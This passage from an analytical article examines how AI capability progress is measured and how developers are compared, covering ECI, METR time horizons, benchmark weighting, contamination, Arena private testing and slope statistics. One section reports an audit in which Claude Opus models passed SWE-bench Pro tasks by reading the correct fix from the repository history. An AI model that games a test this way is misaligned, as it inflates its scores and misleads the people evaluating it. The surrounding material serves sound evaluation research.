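METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, uses an axis with a plainer meaning. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale predicts this quite well through the formula

time horizon = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

Each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to about 0.19 of their units, or 4.5 ECI points, which is close to Epoch AI's rough figure of 5 points from around the index's launch. Linear growth on the ECI therefore corresponds to exponential growth in METR's time horizon. At 5 points per doubling, a developer that gains 15 points a year multiplies its time horizon by eight each year.

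This can reverse a comparison. Suppose a model at ECI 130 has a time horizon of 15 minutes and each further 5 points doubles it. Over one year, Alder and Birch improve as follows:

| | ECI | Gain in points | Time horizon | Gain in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 140 to 150 | 10 | 60 to 240 minutes | 180 |
| Birch | 130 to 142 | 12 | 15 to 79 minutes | 64 |

Birch gained more points and multiplied its time horizon by more (5.3 against 4), but Alder added nearly three times as many minutes. Which of them improved faster depends on whether an extra hour counts as the same amount of progress at every level.

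Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that neither axis measures capability itself. Minutes give odd results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had 719, so in minutes, one small version change was a greater advance than everything in AI before it. Lewis suspects that the exponential trend reflects a fact about people, since the time a person needs for a task grows explosively as the task approaches the limit of their ability. That would make the logarithm of the time horizon, which roughly follows the ECI, the more sensible axis.

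Lewis also doesn't accept ECI points as equal steps of capability, because the logistic curve determines their size. On any given benchmark, going from 50 to 73 percent counts as the same gain as going from 73 to 88. If the curve were a straight line with flat ends, the first gain would be about 1.5 times the second. Benchmark results can't easily settle which curve is right. Lewis notes that Ho and colleagues tried both and got almost the same fit (R², the share of variation explained, was 0.864 for the logistic curve and 0.868 for the straight line).

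Lewis's more serious worry is that benchmarks change in character as models improve, because people design them to separate the models of the day. He calculates that benchmarks released from 2024 on are about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, and many of them test the multi-step reasoning that reasoning models excel at. He suggests that this may have exaggerated the apparent speed-up in AI progress in 2024. METR's task collection has a similar change between its short and long tasks, so its agreement with the ECI may not be independent confirmation. If he is right, a developer whose models are past the point where the tests change would seem to improve faster than one whose models are still below it, even if both were improving at the same rate. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, because the fit may have correctly accounted for the steeper benchmarks.

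The index still has a fair amount in its favor. The fit uses no dates or compute figures, so the nearly straight trend in the results was not built in. Ho and colleagues also tested the index against METR's time horizons, fitting the relationship on about 60 percent of the models and keeping the rest for validation. The R² was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models in common, a high R² can easily occur by chance.

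Lewis accepts that a different curve would preserve the broad shape of the ECI and change only fine details, such as the relative size of two small upgrades. The objection hardly matters for studying the whole field since 2023. It matters more for comparing two developers, which often means comparing such upgrades.

Comparing developers over the same range of scores avoids the problem. If Alder took ten months to go from 130 to 140 and Birch took fourteen, Alder was faster over that range, whether progress is measured in ECI points, in minutes or on any other scale that keeps the models in the same order. The problem arises when the developers cover different ranges, as they did in the table.

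### Effort, tools and harness

Any index also inherits the conditions under which people ran the models. Reasoning models usually have an effort setting, which controls how much intermediate reasoning they write before answering. The older table from Epoch AI lists separate ECI scores for several settings. The limits here are in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes:

| Model | No extended reasoning | Up to 32,000 tokens |
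|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 136.2 | 139.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 138.1 | 142.5 |

GPT-5 scores 150 in the same table, so it leads Sonnet 4.5 by 7.5 or 11.9 points, depending on the setting. The 4.4-point difference between settings is large by the standards of this field. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models of late 2025, from several developers, were within about 0.2 units of each other on their scale, or about 5 ECI points.

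Mixing the settings distorts a slope even more. The two Claude models were released 217 days apart. The improvement between them is 3.1 points a year without extended reasoning and 5.8 with it. Using the score without reasoning for the older model and the score with reasoning for the newer one gives 10.6 points a year. The opposite mix gives an apparent decline of 1.7 points a year.

More effort doesn't always raise the score. GPT-5 scores 150.0 on medium effort and 149.6 on high. Epoch now publishes a single ECI per model, based on its best result on each benchmark. This applies the same rule to every model, but it slightly favors those tested at many settings, because the best of several noisy results tends to be too high.

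The harness, meaning the software, tools and instructions used to run a model, can matter as much as the effort setting. A model that can run code or search the web may solve problems it would otherwise fail. Epoch AI uses consistent set-ups for its own tests, but Ho and colleagues note that the results it collects from elsewhere generally don't use the same set-up for every model. Some of those results come from the developers, who may pick the most flattering figures. Epoch AI tries to limit this by adding its own tests and independent leaderboards, which publish results whether or not they are flattering.

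A harness designed by one developer can badly distort a comparison. Suppose Alder's model scores 60 percent on a set of long puzzles when it runs on the same standard harness as every other developer's model. It scores 95 percent on a harness with Alder's own context-management features, which select what the model keeps in view during a long task when it can't keep everything.

Birch's model scores 30 percent on the standard harness. Alder's model leads it by 30 percentage points with Alder's standard score and by 65 with its other score, but in the 65-point comparison only Alder's model has its own developer's features. The standard scores are therefore fairer for comparing the models themselves. The other score also has some merit, because customers may use a model with its developer's own features, and a neutral harness may suit some models better than others. But then each model should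 run with its own developer's features, and the comparison is between whole products.

A capability index wouldn't remove the difference. If the puzzles had the same steepness as ARC-AGI, a rise from 60 to 95 percent would correspond to about 12 ECI points, or nearly a year of progress at 13 points a year. The other benchmarks in the index would dilute this, but an analyst who used the standard harness for Alder's earlier models and Alder's own features for its newest would still count part of the gain from switching as progress in the model.

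METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol also show the risk of relying on one number. In its June 2026 post on the model's time horizon, METR gave three values and did not consider them robust. It had already cautioned in May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The choice among such values can greatly affect a comparison with another developer. Doubling the time horizon corresponds to roughly 5 ECI points, or between four and five months of progress at the pace Ho and colleagues measured.

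## Choosing benchmarks without favouring one developer

A capability index puts models on one scale, but the choice of benchmarks can determine which developer comes out ahead.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 two days later. In a table of scores from Epoch AI, Opus 4.1 leads GPT-5 by 60 percent to 57 on SimpleBench, a set of common-sense puzzles. GPT-5 leads by 25 percent to 7 on FrontierMath, and by 66 to 33 on VPCT, which tests whether a model understands simple physical scenes.

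In the same table, which developer was improving faster depends on the benchmark. Measured from each developer's best score among models it had released by the end of October 2024, Anthropic gained 19 percentage points on SimpleBench and OpenAI gained 15. On FrontierMath, Anthropic gained 5 points and OpenAI gained 23.

### Strong and weak subjects

These differences are partly systematic. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares each Claude model's general ECI with two narrower versions of the index, one for software engineering and one for mathematics. It includes only Claude models with at least two benchmarks in each subject. Epoch AI puts the narrower versions on the same scale as the general one, so a model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well in mathematics as expected of a model with a general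 score of 160.

Most generations of Claude, including the recent ones, score higher on software engineering than on the general index, and lower on mathematics. The mathematics gap may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are both within one point of their general scores, while earlier models had larger gaps. The general index includes the software benchmarks, so Claude's strength in them also raises its general score, and the comparison probably understates how uneven Claude's performance is.

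A constant strength or weakness in one subject doesn't affect a developer's slope, just as a constant release delay doesn't, but a changing one affects it. If a developer's models start the year 4 points lower in mathematics than on the general index and close that gap by the end of it, the developer gains 4 more points that year on the mathematics index than on the general one. If Claude's mathematics gap really is closing, mathematics benchmarks make Anthropic's recent progress look faster than the general index does.

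In an earlier analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI found a similar pattern without looking for it. The analysis used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that explain the most variation between models. The data covered benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. Epoch filled in missing scores from similar cases.

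The first weighted sum accounted for about half the variation. All its weights were positive, so it seems to measure general capability. The second had positive weights for tests of long, practical computer tasks, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35). It had negative weights for vision tests, such as VideoMME (−0.35), and for the hardest FrontierMath problems (−0.26). The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, with GPT-5 at the bottom.

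The evidence for this second dimension is fairly weak. The dimension was barely larger than what Epoch found in random data of the same shape, so Epoch calls it "borderline significant". Filling in a Claude model's missing scores from similar models may also make the Claude family look more distinctive than it is. Researchers also disagree on how many dimensions there are. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts Burnell and colleagues (2023), who found three separate abilities in language models, with Ilic (2023), who found one.

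Benchmarks tend to rank models similarly. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks ranked the models in the same order. Pairs from different subjects correlated nearly as strongly as pairs from the same subject. But some of this correlation comes from including models released years apart, which almost any benchmark will rank correctly. Epoch cautions that rankings might differ more for models released within a short period, as rival developers' latest models are.

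### How weights can reverse a ranking

Suppose Alder gains 16 points a year in software engineering and 8 in mathematics, while Birch gains 9 and 14. An index has to weight the two subjects somehow:

| | Software | Mathematics | Index, 70% software and 30% mathematics | Index, 30% software and 70% mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 16 | 8 | 13.6 | 10.4 |
| Birch | 9 | 14 | 10.5 | 12.5 |

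Alder improves faster with the first set of weights and Birch with the second. They improve equally fast when software has a weight of 6 / (6 + 7), or about 46 percent, where 6 is Birch's advantage in mathematics and 7 is Alder's in software. Publishing this break-even weight is more useful than defending one set of weights, because readers can see how much the weights would have to change to reverse the result. If Alder were faster in both subjects, no set of weights could put Birch ahead.

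Some indexes state their weights. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes an equal-weight average of three benchmarks. The ECI has no stated subject weights, but adding several benchmarks in one subject gives that subject more influence. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Epoch began tracking 22 more benchmarks in about a month, and seven of the latest additions are used in the ECI.

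Replacing a single benchmark can reorder the leaders. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, with DeepSWE in its Coding Agent Index, as The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports. Although neither model had changed, OpenAI's programming tool Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 points to 76, which put it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, at 73.

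GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests. Its index score rose 11 points when DeepSWE replaced SWE-bench Pro. If the index already gave three benchmarks equal weight, GPT-5.5 scored about 33 points higher on DeepSWE than on SWE-bench Pro.

### Missing scores

Developers choose which results to publish when they launch a model. An index can handle missing scores as long as the reason they are missing is unrelated to how well the model did.

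Suppose Alder's model has a true capability of 140, and four benchmarks give separate estimates of 136, 139, 141 and 144. The average of the four is correct. If two results are missing at random, perhaps because the tester ran out of money, the average of the other two can range from 137.5 to 142.5, but it is as likely to be too low as too high. If Alder withholds the two lowest results, the average is 142.5.

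Collecting more benchmarks reduces the error from scores missing at random, but not the bias from a developer publishing only its better scores. Suppose there are 40 benchmarks, each with an independent error of 3 points. If a random half are missing, the average of the other 20 has a typical error of about 0.7 points. If Alder publishes only the better half, the average is about 2.4 points too high, and the same would be true with 400 benchmarks. The usual margin of error would not reflect this bias, since it shrinks as the number of scores grows.

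The index adjusts for benchmark difficulty, so skipping a benchmark on which every model does badly doesn't bias the comparison. Bias arises when a developer skips a benchmark because its model did worse on it than its other results would predict.

If Alder is equally selective at every release, its reported scores are too high but its rate of improvement is right. If it starts withholding bad results between its first model and its last, its measured improvement is a couple of points too large. An analyst can look for this by tracking which benchmarks disappear from one launch announcement to the next. Developers drop some benchmarks for good reasons, so a disappearance is only a reason to investigate further.

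### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Developers can be selective about models as well as benchmarks. Arena, formerly LMArena and before that Chatbot Arena, asks users to choose between two anonymous answers. On the scale usually used to score such votes, a model with a 50-point lead wins about 57 percent of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined a sample of these contests from January to March 2025 and identified the developers of the anonymous models. Meta had 27 private variants on the site before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. Because the site published scores only for released models, a developer could test many variants and publish the best result.

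Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, so they have an interest in the matter. They also tried the method themselves, entering the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. In a simulation, picking the best of 20 variants raised the score by about 50 points.

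Arena replied that the real effect was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it faded as new votes came in. It also noted that the two scores for the identical model were within each other's margins of error. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer that can choose among noisy scores benefits by picking one that is high by chance.

The two estimates measure different things. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note on an earlier simulation that showed a 100-point gain, distinguishes picking a variant that is better from picking one that scored well by luck. Arena considers the first a legitimate use of a benchmark, and it simulated identical variants to isolate the second. The researchers' simulation seems to include both, so its result depends on how much they assumed the variants differed.

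Luck can still add more than 11 points to a score when there are fewer votes. One of the scores for the identical model had a margin of about ±21 points. If that is a 95 percent interval, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 20 points too high. Fresh votes after the release would remove this advantage, provided the released model is the one users had been voting on.

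The Llama 4 model that scored highly on LMArena was not the version Meta released for download. Willison (2025) reproduces a statement in which LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that the high-scoring entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena added the released version as a separate entry.

Singh and colleagues also object that developers with many models on the site collect more of its users' questions and can train on them. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of all the data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 percent.

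LMArena has changed some of its rules since then. It had described anonymous testing in its *Chatbot Arena Policy* since March 2024, but in its reply it promised to say explicitly that developers could test several variants. By September 2025, it had done so and had also begun to mark a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrived after release. Arena's April 2026 policy adds a rule for models that appear on the site shortly before their public release. The developer must confirm in writing that the version on the site is identical to the public one, and Arena removes the entry if they turn out to differ.

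The site did not adopt the two strictest proposals from Singh and colleagues, which were to publish every private result and to cap the number of variants, for example at three per developer. Developers can still test several variants and see the results privately. The new rules do more to correct for lucky scores than for the advantage a developer gains by testing many variants and choosing the one Arena's users like best. None of this affects the ECI directly, because Epoch leaves out scores of this type.

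### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

OpenAI examined two widely used programming benchmarks in 2026 and advised against both. The first was SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks based on real bug reports from 12 public software projects. A model writes a fix without seeing the tests that will check it, and solves the task only if the fix passes them all.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent. The most common fault was a test that rejected correct solutions because they differed from the original in some detail. One test, for example, required a specific function name that was not in the task description. The 59.4 percent applies only to these 138 tasks, but it amounts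 to about 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the whole benchmark.

OpenAI also checked for contamination, which occurs when models have seen the tasks or solutions in training. It had GPT-5 question a GPT-5.2 model, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

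A task that no model can pass affects all developers alike. Suppose 16 percent of tasks are impossible, and Alder's model would solve 90 percent of the rest and Birch's 80 percent. The models score about 76 and 67 percent, so the gap narrows slightly but the ranking is still correct. Now suppose Birch's model has memorised the original fixes for half of the impossible tasks. Its score rises 8 points to about 75 percent, almost equal to Alder's, although it is no better at programming.

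Contamination therefore biases a comparison of scores when one developer's models have seen more of the answers than another's, and it biases a comparison of rates of improvement when that difference changes over time. OpenAI showed that models from all three developers had seen some answers, but it didn't show which models had seen the most, so its results can't be used to correct the scores.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July. The best models' scores on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4 percent of the benchmark), and a panel of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1 percent).

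Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 72.6 percent of the tasks are sound, so a model that scores 80.3 percent must be passing some of the broken ones. Some of these have tests so lax that an incomplete fix passes, and models may pass others by guessing what the test requires or by finding the answer.

Models could find the answer because the test environment included each project's full history, which contained the correct fix. VentureBeat reports an audit by Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, in which Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had each passed by reading the answer in more than 12 percent of the runs reviewed. Most other models ignored it. The speaker in a conference talk summarised by AI Engineer put attempts to recover the answer, successful or not, at 25 percent for Opus 4.6, 18 percent for Opus 4.7, about 1 percent for Gemini models and none for GPT models. The talk gave no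 exact number of runs, and Datacurve has a rival benchmark to promote.

This fault favored one developer, so unlike an impossible task, it could bias a ranking. It raised Anthropic's scores but may have lowered the company's measured rate of improvement. If Opus 4.7 copied less often than Opus 4.6, it received fewer unearned points, and the benchmark understated the improvement between them.

Copying explains only part of the reversal in the Coding Agent Index. Codex overtook Claude Code with an 11-point rise of its own, which came from removing a test on which GPT-5.5 had done unusually badly. It isn't clear how much of that poor result came from faulty tasks and how much from a real weakness.

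### Checking a comparison

The simplest protection is to choose the benchmarks before looking at the scores, then use the same ones for every model from every developer. This is hard to sustain because benchmarks become too easy as models improve. DeepSWE was one of the three components of version 1.5 of the Coding Agent Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Methodik des Coding Agent Index*, but it is not in version 2.1. When the set changes, the analyst has to rerun the older models on the new benchmarks, or at least calculate each slope within a single version.

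Independent runs protect against selective reporting by developers, and they can give every model the same harness. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes running all models through one simple command-line program instead of each developer's own software. The tester should also delete the later project history so that models can't find the answers in it. But independent testers change their methods too. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes a significant upgrade to its harness in February 2026, so a rate of improvement calculated from runs before and after that date may partly reflect the upgrade.

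Private tasks help to detect contamination. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* has 731 public tasks, 858 that the company holds back and 276 from the private code of start-ups. A lower score on private tasks is weak evidence of contamination by itself, because those tasks may be harder. Unequal drops are stronger evidence, for example if Alder's score falls from 60 percent to 50 while Birch's falls from 60 to 35. Even private tasks can leak over time, because testing a closed model usually means sending the questions to its developer.

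The last check is to leave out one group of benchmarks at a time and calculate the slopes again. Suppose that Alder and Birch also gain 12 and 11 points a year in science, and that the index gives each subject equal weight:

| Subjects included | Alder's slope | Birch's slope |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science | 12 | 11.3 |
| Mathematics and science | 10 | 12.5 |
| Software and science | 14 | 10 |
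| Software and mathematics | 12 | 11.5 |

Alder's lead depends on the software benchmarks. Alder is improving faster at software and Birch at mathematics, with little difference overall. Removing whole subjects is better than removing single benchmarks, because several software benchmarks can share a bias that remains when only one is removed. Similarly, removing every score that came from a developer tests for selective reporting, and removing every benchmark with public answers tests for contamination.

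Anyone can try this on real models with the tool behind Epoch's subject scores, which lets users design their own version of the ECI. Each version may stretch the scale differently, so the ratio of the two developers' slopes is the figure to compare between versions.

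## Fitting and comparing slopes from few releases

An analyst with dated scores on one scale can fit a straight line through each developer's releases and compare the slopes. But a slope fitted to only a few releases has a wide margin of error, and most of the differences people hope to find are smaller than that margin.

### The slope and its standard error

The usual method is least squares, which picks the line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances to the points. If release *i* has date *tᵢ* (in years) and score *yᵢ*, and *t̄* and *ȳ* are the averages, then

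slope = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

The scatter *s* is the typical distance of a score from the line. To get it, add up the squared distances, divide by *n* − 2, where *n* is the number of releases, and take the square root. The standard error of the slope, which is the typical size of its random error, is then

standard error = s / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

Suppose Alder releases a model every four months for a year, and the four models score 130, 137, 138 and 145. The fitted slope is 13.8 points a year, with a standard error of 2.5, and the scatter around the line is 1.9 points. The 95 percent interval extends on either side of the slope by the standard error times a number from Student's *t* distribution, which allows for having estimated the scatter from the same few points. That number is about 2 with many releases but 4.3 with four, so Alder's interval runs from about 3 to 25 points a year,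 even though its scores lie fairly close to the line.

To compare Alder with Birch, divide the difference between their slopes by its own standard error:

t = (slope of Alder − slope of Birch) / √(SE of Alder² + SE of Birch²)

The difference between the slopes is significant at the 5 percent level if *t* exceeds the cut-off from the *t* distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the total number of releases minus 4. If the true slopes were equal, chance would produce a *t* this large only one time in twenty. Two slopes can differ significantly even if their intervals overlap a little.

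### How large a difference has to be

For *n* evenly spaced releases over *T* years, the sum under the square root is T² × n(n + 1) / (12(n − 1)), so anyone can work out in advance how large a difference a comparison could detect. If the scatter is 2 points for both developers and each has eight releases over two years, the sum is 3.43 and each slope has a standard error of 1.08. The difference between the slopes has a standard error of 1.53. With a cut-off of 2.18, the fitted slopes must differ by more than 1.53 × 2.18 = 3.3 points a year for the comparison to detect a difference.

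| Releases by each developer | Period | Standard error of each slope | Smallest difference that reaches the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 year | 2.7 | 10.5 |
| 8 | 1 year | 2.2 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 2 years | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 2 years | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| 12 | 3 years | 0.6 | 1.8 |

Epoch AI estimates that the whole frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. With four releases each in one year, a developer improving at that rate would be only just distinguishable from a rival improving a quarter as fast. With eight releases each over two years, the two would be distinguishable if the rival improved by about 10.7 points a year or less.

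Observing over a longer period helps more than counting extra releases. Doubling the period halves the smallest detectable difference, while doubling the number of releases within the same period cuts it by a bit more than a third. The reduction from extra releases is smaller if they are minor updates of one underlying model, since they share whatever made the first release score high or low.

These limits are lenient, because the test will detect a true difference of exactly 3.3 points only about half the time. For an 80 percent chance of detection, the true difference has to be about 4.7 points. With four releases each over a year, it has to be about 14 points, which is as large as the frontier slope. So two developers may be improving at quite different rates even when a comparison finds no significant difference.

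### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google since September 2024

The scores that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026 are enough to compare developers. They run to mid-August, before GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4. The fits below use the best model that each developer released in each calendar quarter, starting with September 2024. This rule avoids judgments about model names or sizes and stops a developer from filling the list with small updates. It gives nine models for OpenAI, eight for Anthropic (which released nothing that September) and nine for Google.

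| Models included | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of each quarter from September 2024 | 14.1 (12.4 to 15.8) | 15.9 (13.3 to 18.5) | 12.9 (9.0 to 16.9) |
| Same, from April 2024 | 15.0 (13.3 to 16.7) | 15.6 (13.7 to 17.4) | 13.6 (10.5 to 16.6) |
| Same, from January 2025 | 14.6 (12.0 to 17.1) | 15.9 (12.0 to 19.7) | 10.0 (3.9 to 16.1) |
| First row with any one model dropped | 13.6 to 14.9 | 15.0 to 16.5 | 12.1 to 13.7 |
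| Every model that beat the developer's own record | 14.1 (12.2 to 15.9) | 15.4 (12.9 to 17.9) | 14.1 (10.1 to 18.0) |

The figures are points a year, with 95 percent intervals in brackets. The fourth row gives the lowest and highest slopes instead.

Anthropic has the steepest line in every row where the three are directly comparable, but none of the differences in the first row is significant. Anthropic's line is steeper than OpenAI's by 1.8 points a year, give or take 2.8, and steeper than Google's by 2.9, give or take 4.3. The scatter around the lines is 1.3 points for OpenAI, 1.7 for Anthropic and 3.0 for Google, so the 2 points used in the detection table was about right.

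Google's slope depends most on the starting date. Google's best score rose 9.5 points between Gemini 2.0 Flash in December 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. A series that starts in January 2025 omits that gain because its first point is Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google's slope falls from 12.9 to 10.0. Starting earlier raises OpenAI's slope because the series then includes the 7.8-point gain from GPT-4o to o1-mini, OpenAI's first reasoning model on the list.

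Claude Fable 5 influences Anthropic's line more than any other release. Points near either end of a series have more leverage on the slope than points in the middle, and Fable 5 is both late and well above the line. On the records-only series, Anthropic's slope is steeper than OpenAI's by 1.3 points a year. The same fit done on 1 June 2026, eight days before Fable 5 came out, would have given a difference of 0.3.

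Seemingly minor choices in the analysis can even produce a statistically significant result. OpenAI sells a more expensive Pro version of some models, and a Pro version is its best model in four of the nine quarters, three of them since late 2025. In the most recent generations, the Pro versions scored roughly 2 or 3 points above the ordinary ones. Leaving them out lowers OpenAI's slope from 14.1 to 12.8 points a year, slightly below Google's. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is then 3.0 points a year, which is significant at the 5 percent level.

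One could defend that choice on the ground that the Pro versions hardly feature in the early part of the series. But Fable 5 also belongs to a class above Anthropic's Opus models, and there was nothing like it in 2024. Replacing it with Opus 4.8 brings the lead down to 2.0, which no longer passes. Someone who tried several rules and reported only the significant one would have a publishable finding and no good evidence. (Testing three pairs of developers instead of one already raises the chance of at least one false alarm from 5 percent to about 12.)

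Comparing OpenAI's slope with the frontier slope of 14 also isn't a fair test, because OpenAI made ten of the 13 record-setting models behind that figure. Google made two and Anthropic made one. The OpenAI and frontier slopes are close largely because of this overlap.

### Why the ordinary standard errors are too small

The formulas assume that the scores' errors are independent and that the analyst didn't use the scores to decide which models to keep, but neither is true here.

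Keeping only record scores biases the slope upward and also distorts its standard error. Suppose a developer releases five equally good models at three-month intervals, and they score 150, 152, 149, 153 and 151. A line through all five has a slope of 1.2 points a year with a standard error of 2.2, which is consistent with no progress. Only the 150, 152 and 153 are records, and a line through those three has a slope of 3.7 with a standard error of 1.5. Selecting the records tripled the apparent progress and made the estimate look more precise. These effects are much smaller, though still present, when the true improvement between releases is large compared with the error in the scores, as it usually has been since 2024.

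The other failure comes from fitting all the scores together. If the index overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, every recent model that did well on them scores too high. Suppose this error grows steadily from 0 to 2 points over a two-year series. The slope is then 1 point a year too high, but the scores lie just as close to the fitted line, so the standard error doesn't change. Much of this error cancels when one developer's slope is subtracted from another's, but not if their models were tested on different benchmarks.

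A slope fitted to few releases can change substantially when the index scores are revised. In an earlier edition from Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 and Gemini 3 Pro 154.0. In the September 2026 data, they scored 153.3 and 153.1, so their order reversed. With GPT-5 fixed at 150 in both editions, OpenAI's rate of improvement over the four months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 was 5.9 points a year using the earlier scores and 9.6 using the later ones.

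Epoch AI accounts for shared errors by resampling. It fits 500 versions of the index, each to a resampled set of the data, and refits the frontier trend in each one. The middle 90 percent of those slopes is the interval for the trend. Within each version, an error in a benchmark's difficulty shifts many models' scores at once, as it would in reality.

This still leaves out the ordinary unevenness of progress, because every version contains the same models. When Epoch forecasts the next record-setting model, it adds this unevenness back by drawing from a *t* distribution around the line in each version. The same approach would work for comparing two developers. In each version, an analyst could fit both lines, draw a plausible slope for each from its own *t* distribution, and subtract one slope from the other. The spread of the 500 differences is a more realistic margin of error than the formula's,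 although it wouldn't correct for keeping only record-setting models.

### Looking for a bend

A slope can also change partway through a series. The test for this is to fit two lines that meet at a breakpoint and compare their slopes. This works reasonably well for the field as a whole, which has enough models. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began growing 40 percent faster around October of that year. Even with that many models, the two estimates differ by about six months in the date of the change and by about a factor of two in its size.

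With one developer, a late breakpoint leaves very few models after it, so the estimated later slope can depend heavily on the breakpoint's date. Suppose a developer has been improving by 13.6 points a year and its newest model scores 5.8 points above that trend line. If the breakpoint is a year before that model, the later slope is 13.6 + 5.8 = 19.4 points a year, or 1.4 times the earlier one. If the breakpoint is two months before, the same 5.8 points were gained in a sixth of a year, so the later slope is 13.6 + 34.8 = 48.4 points a year, or 3.6 times the earlier one.

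Both numbers come from Anthropic, which published a test of this kind in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It remains the most detailed attempt by any developer to measure a change in its own pace. Anthropic ran the test to check whether AI had doubled the rate of progress, a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic reasons that if progress hasn't accelerated at all, then AI isn't accelerating it.

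### The Anthropic ECI

Anthropic used Epoch's method and added its own data to produce the Anthropic ECI (AECI), which draws on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Anthropic uses the best-scoring setting for each of its models and leaves out any model that doesn't beat its previous best model. It then places a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn, each time dividing the slope after the breakpoint by the slope before it.

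The ratio of the later slope to the earlier one ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the breakpoint. On Anthropic's chart, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5. It rises from 15.7 to 67.4 with the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, the model immediately before Mythos Preview. In that case, the later slope depends almost entirely on one model's score.

Anthropic did more checking than most outsiders would. It tested whether the ratio held up when groups of benchmarks and models were removed. It also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model looks like a break from the trend when it first appears. Anthropic reports that the ratio was relatively stable when it removed data, but that the size of the bend "varies significantly across dataset and methodological changes". It names the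 choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty.

The system card for Claude Opus 4.7, released later in April, has a simpler and more informative version of the test. It fits one straight line through the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 and finds a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above that line, or about five months of progress at the old rate. Opus 4.7 is only 1.0 point above it.

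The error in Mythos Preview's score determines whether 5.8 points is more than noise. The score is imprecise because few of the benchmarks were hard enough for the model. A later card gives the score a 95 percent interval that extends 2.7 points below the estimate, and a score at that lower end would still be clearly above the line.

But Anthropic gets its intervals by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80 percent of the benchmarks. Any two of those subsets share most of their benchmarks, so the results vary less than they would between two separately chosen sets (about half as much, for a simple average). If Anthropic didn't correct for this, and its description mentions no correction, the interval should extend about 5.4 points below the score, almost to the trend line. The line is also uncertain because it is fitted to eight models. Mythos Preview was probably above the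 trend, but its score alone isn't enough to be sure.

### What later models did to the trend

More models are the best remedy, and Anthropic has added several.

| Model (2026) | Anthropic ECI | 95% interval | Points above the old line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 158.9 | 156.2 to 162.8 | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (April) | 154.1 | | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May) | 155.5 | | about 1 |
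| Claude Mythos 5 (June) | 161.3 | 157.3 to 165.4 | about 6 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 162.1 | 158.0 to 167.3 | about 5 |

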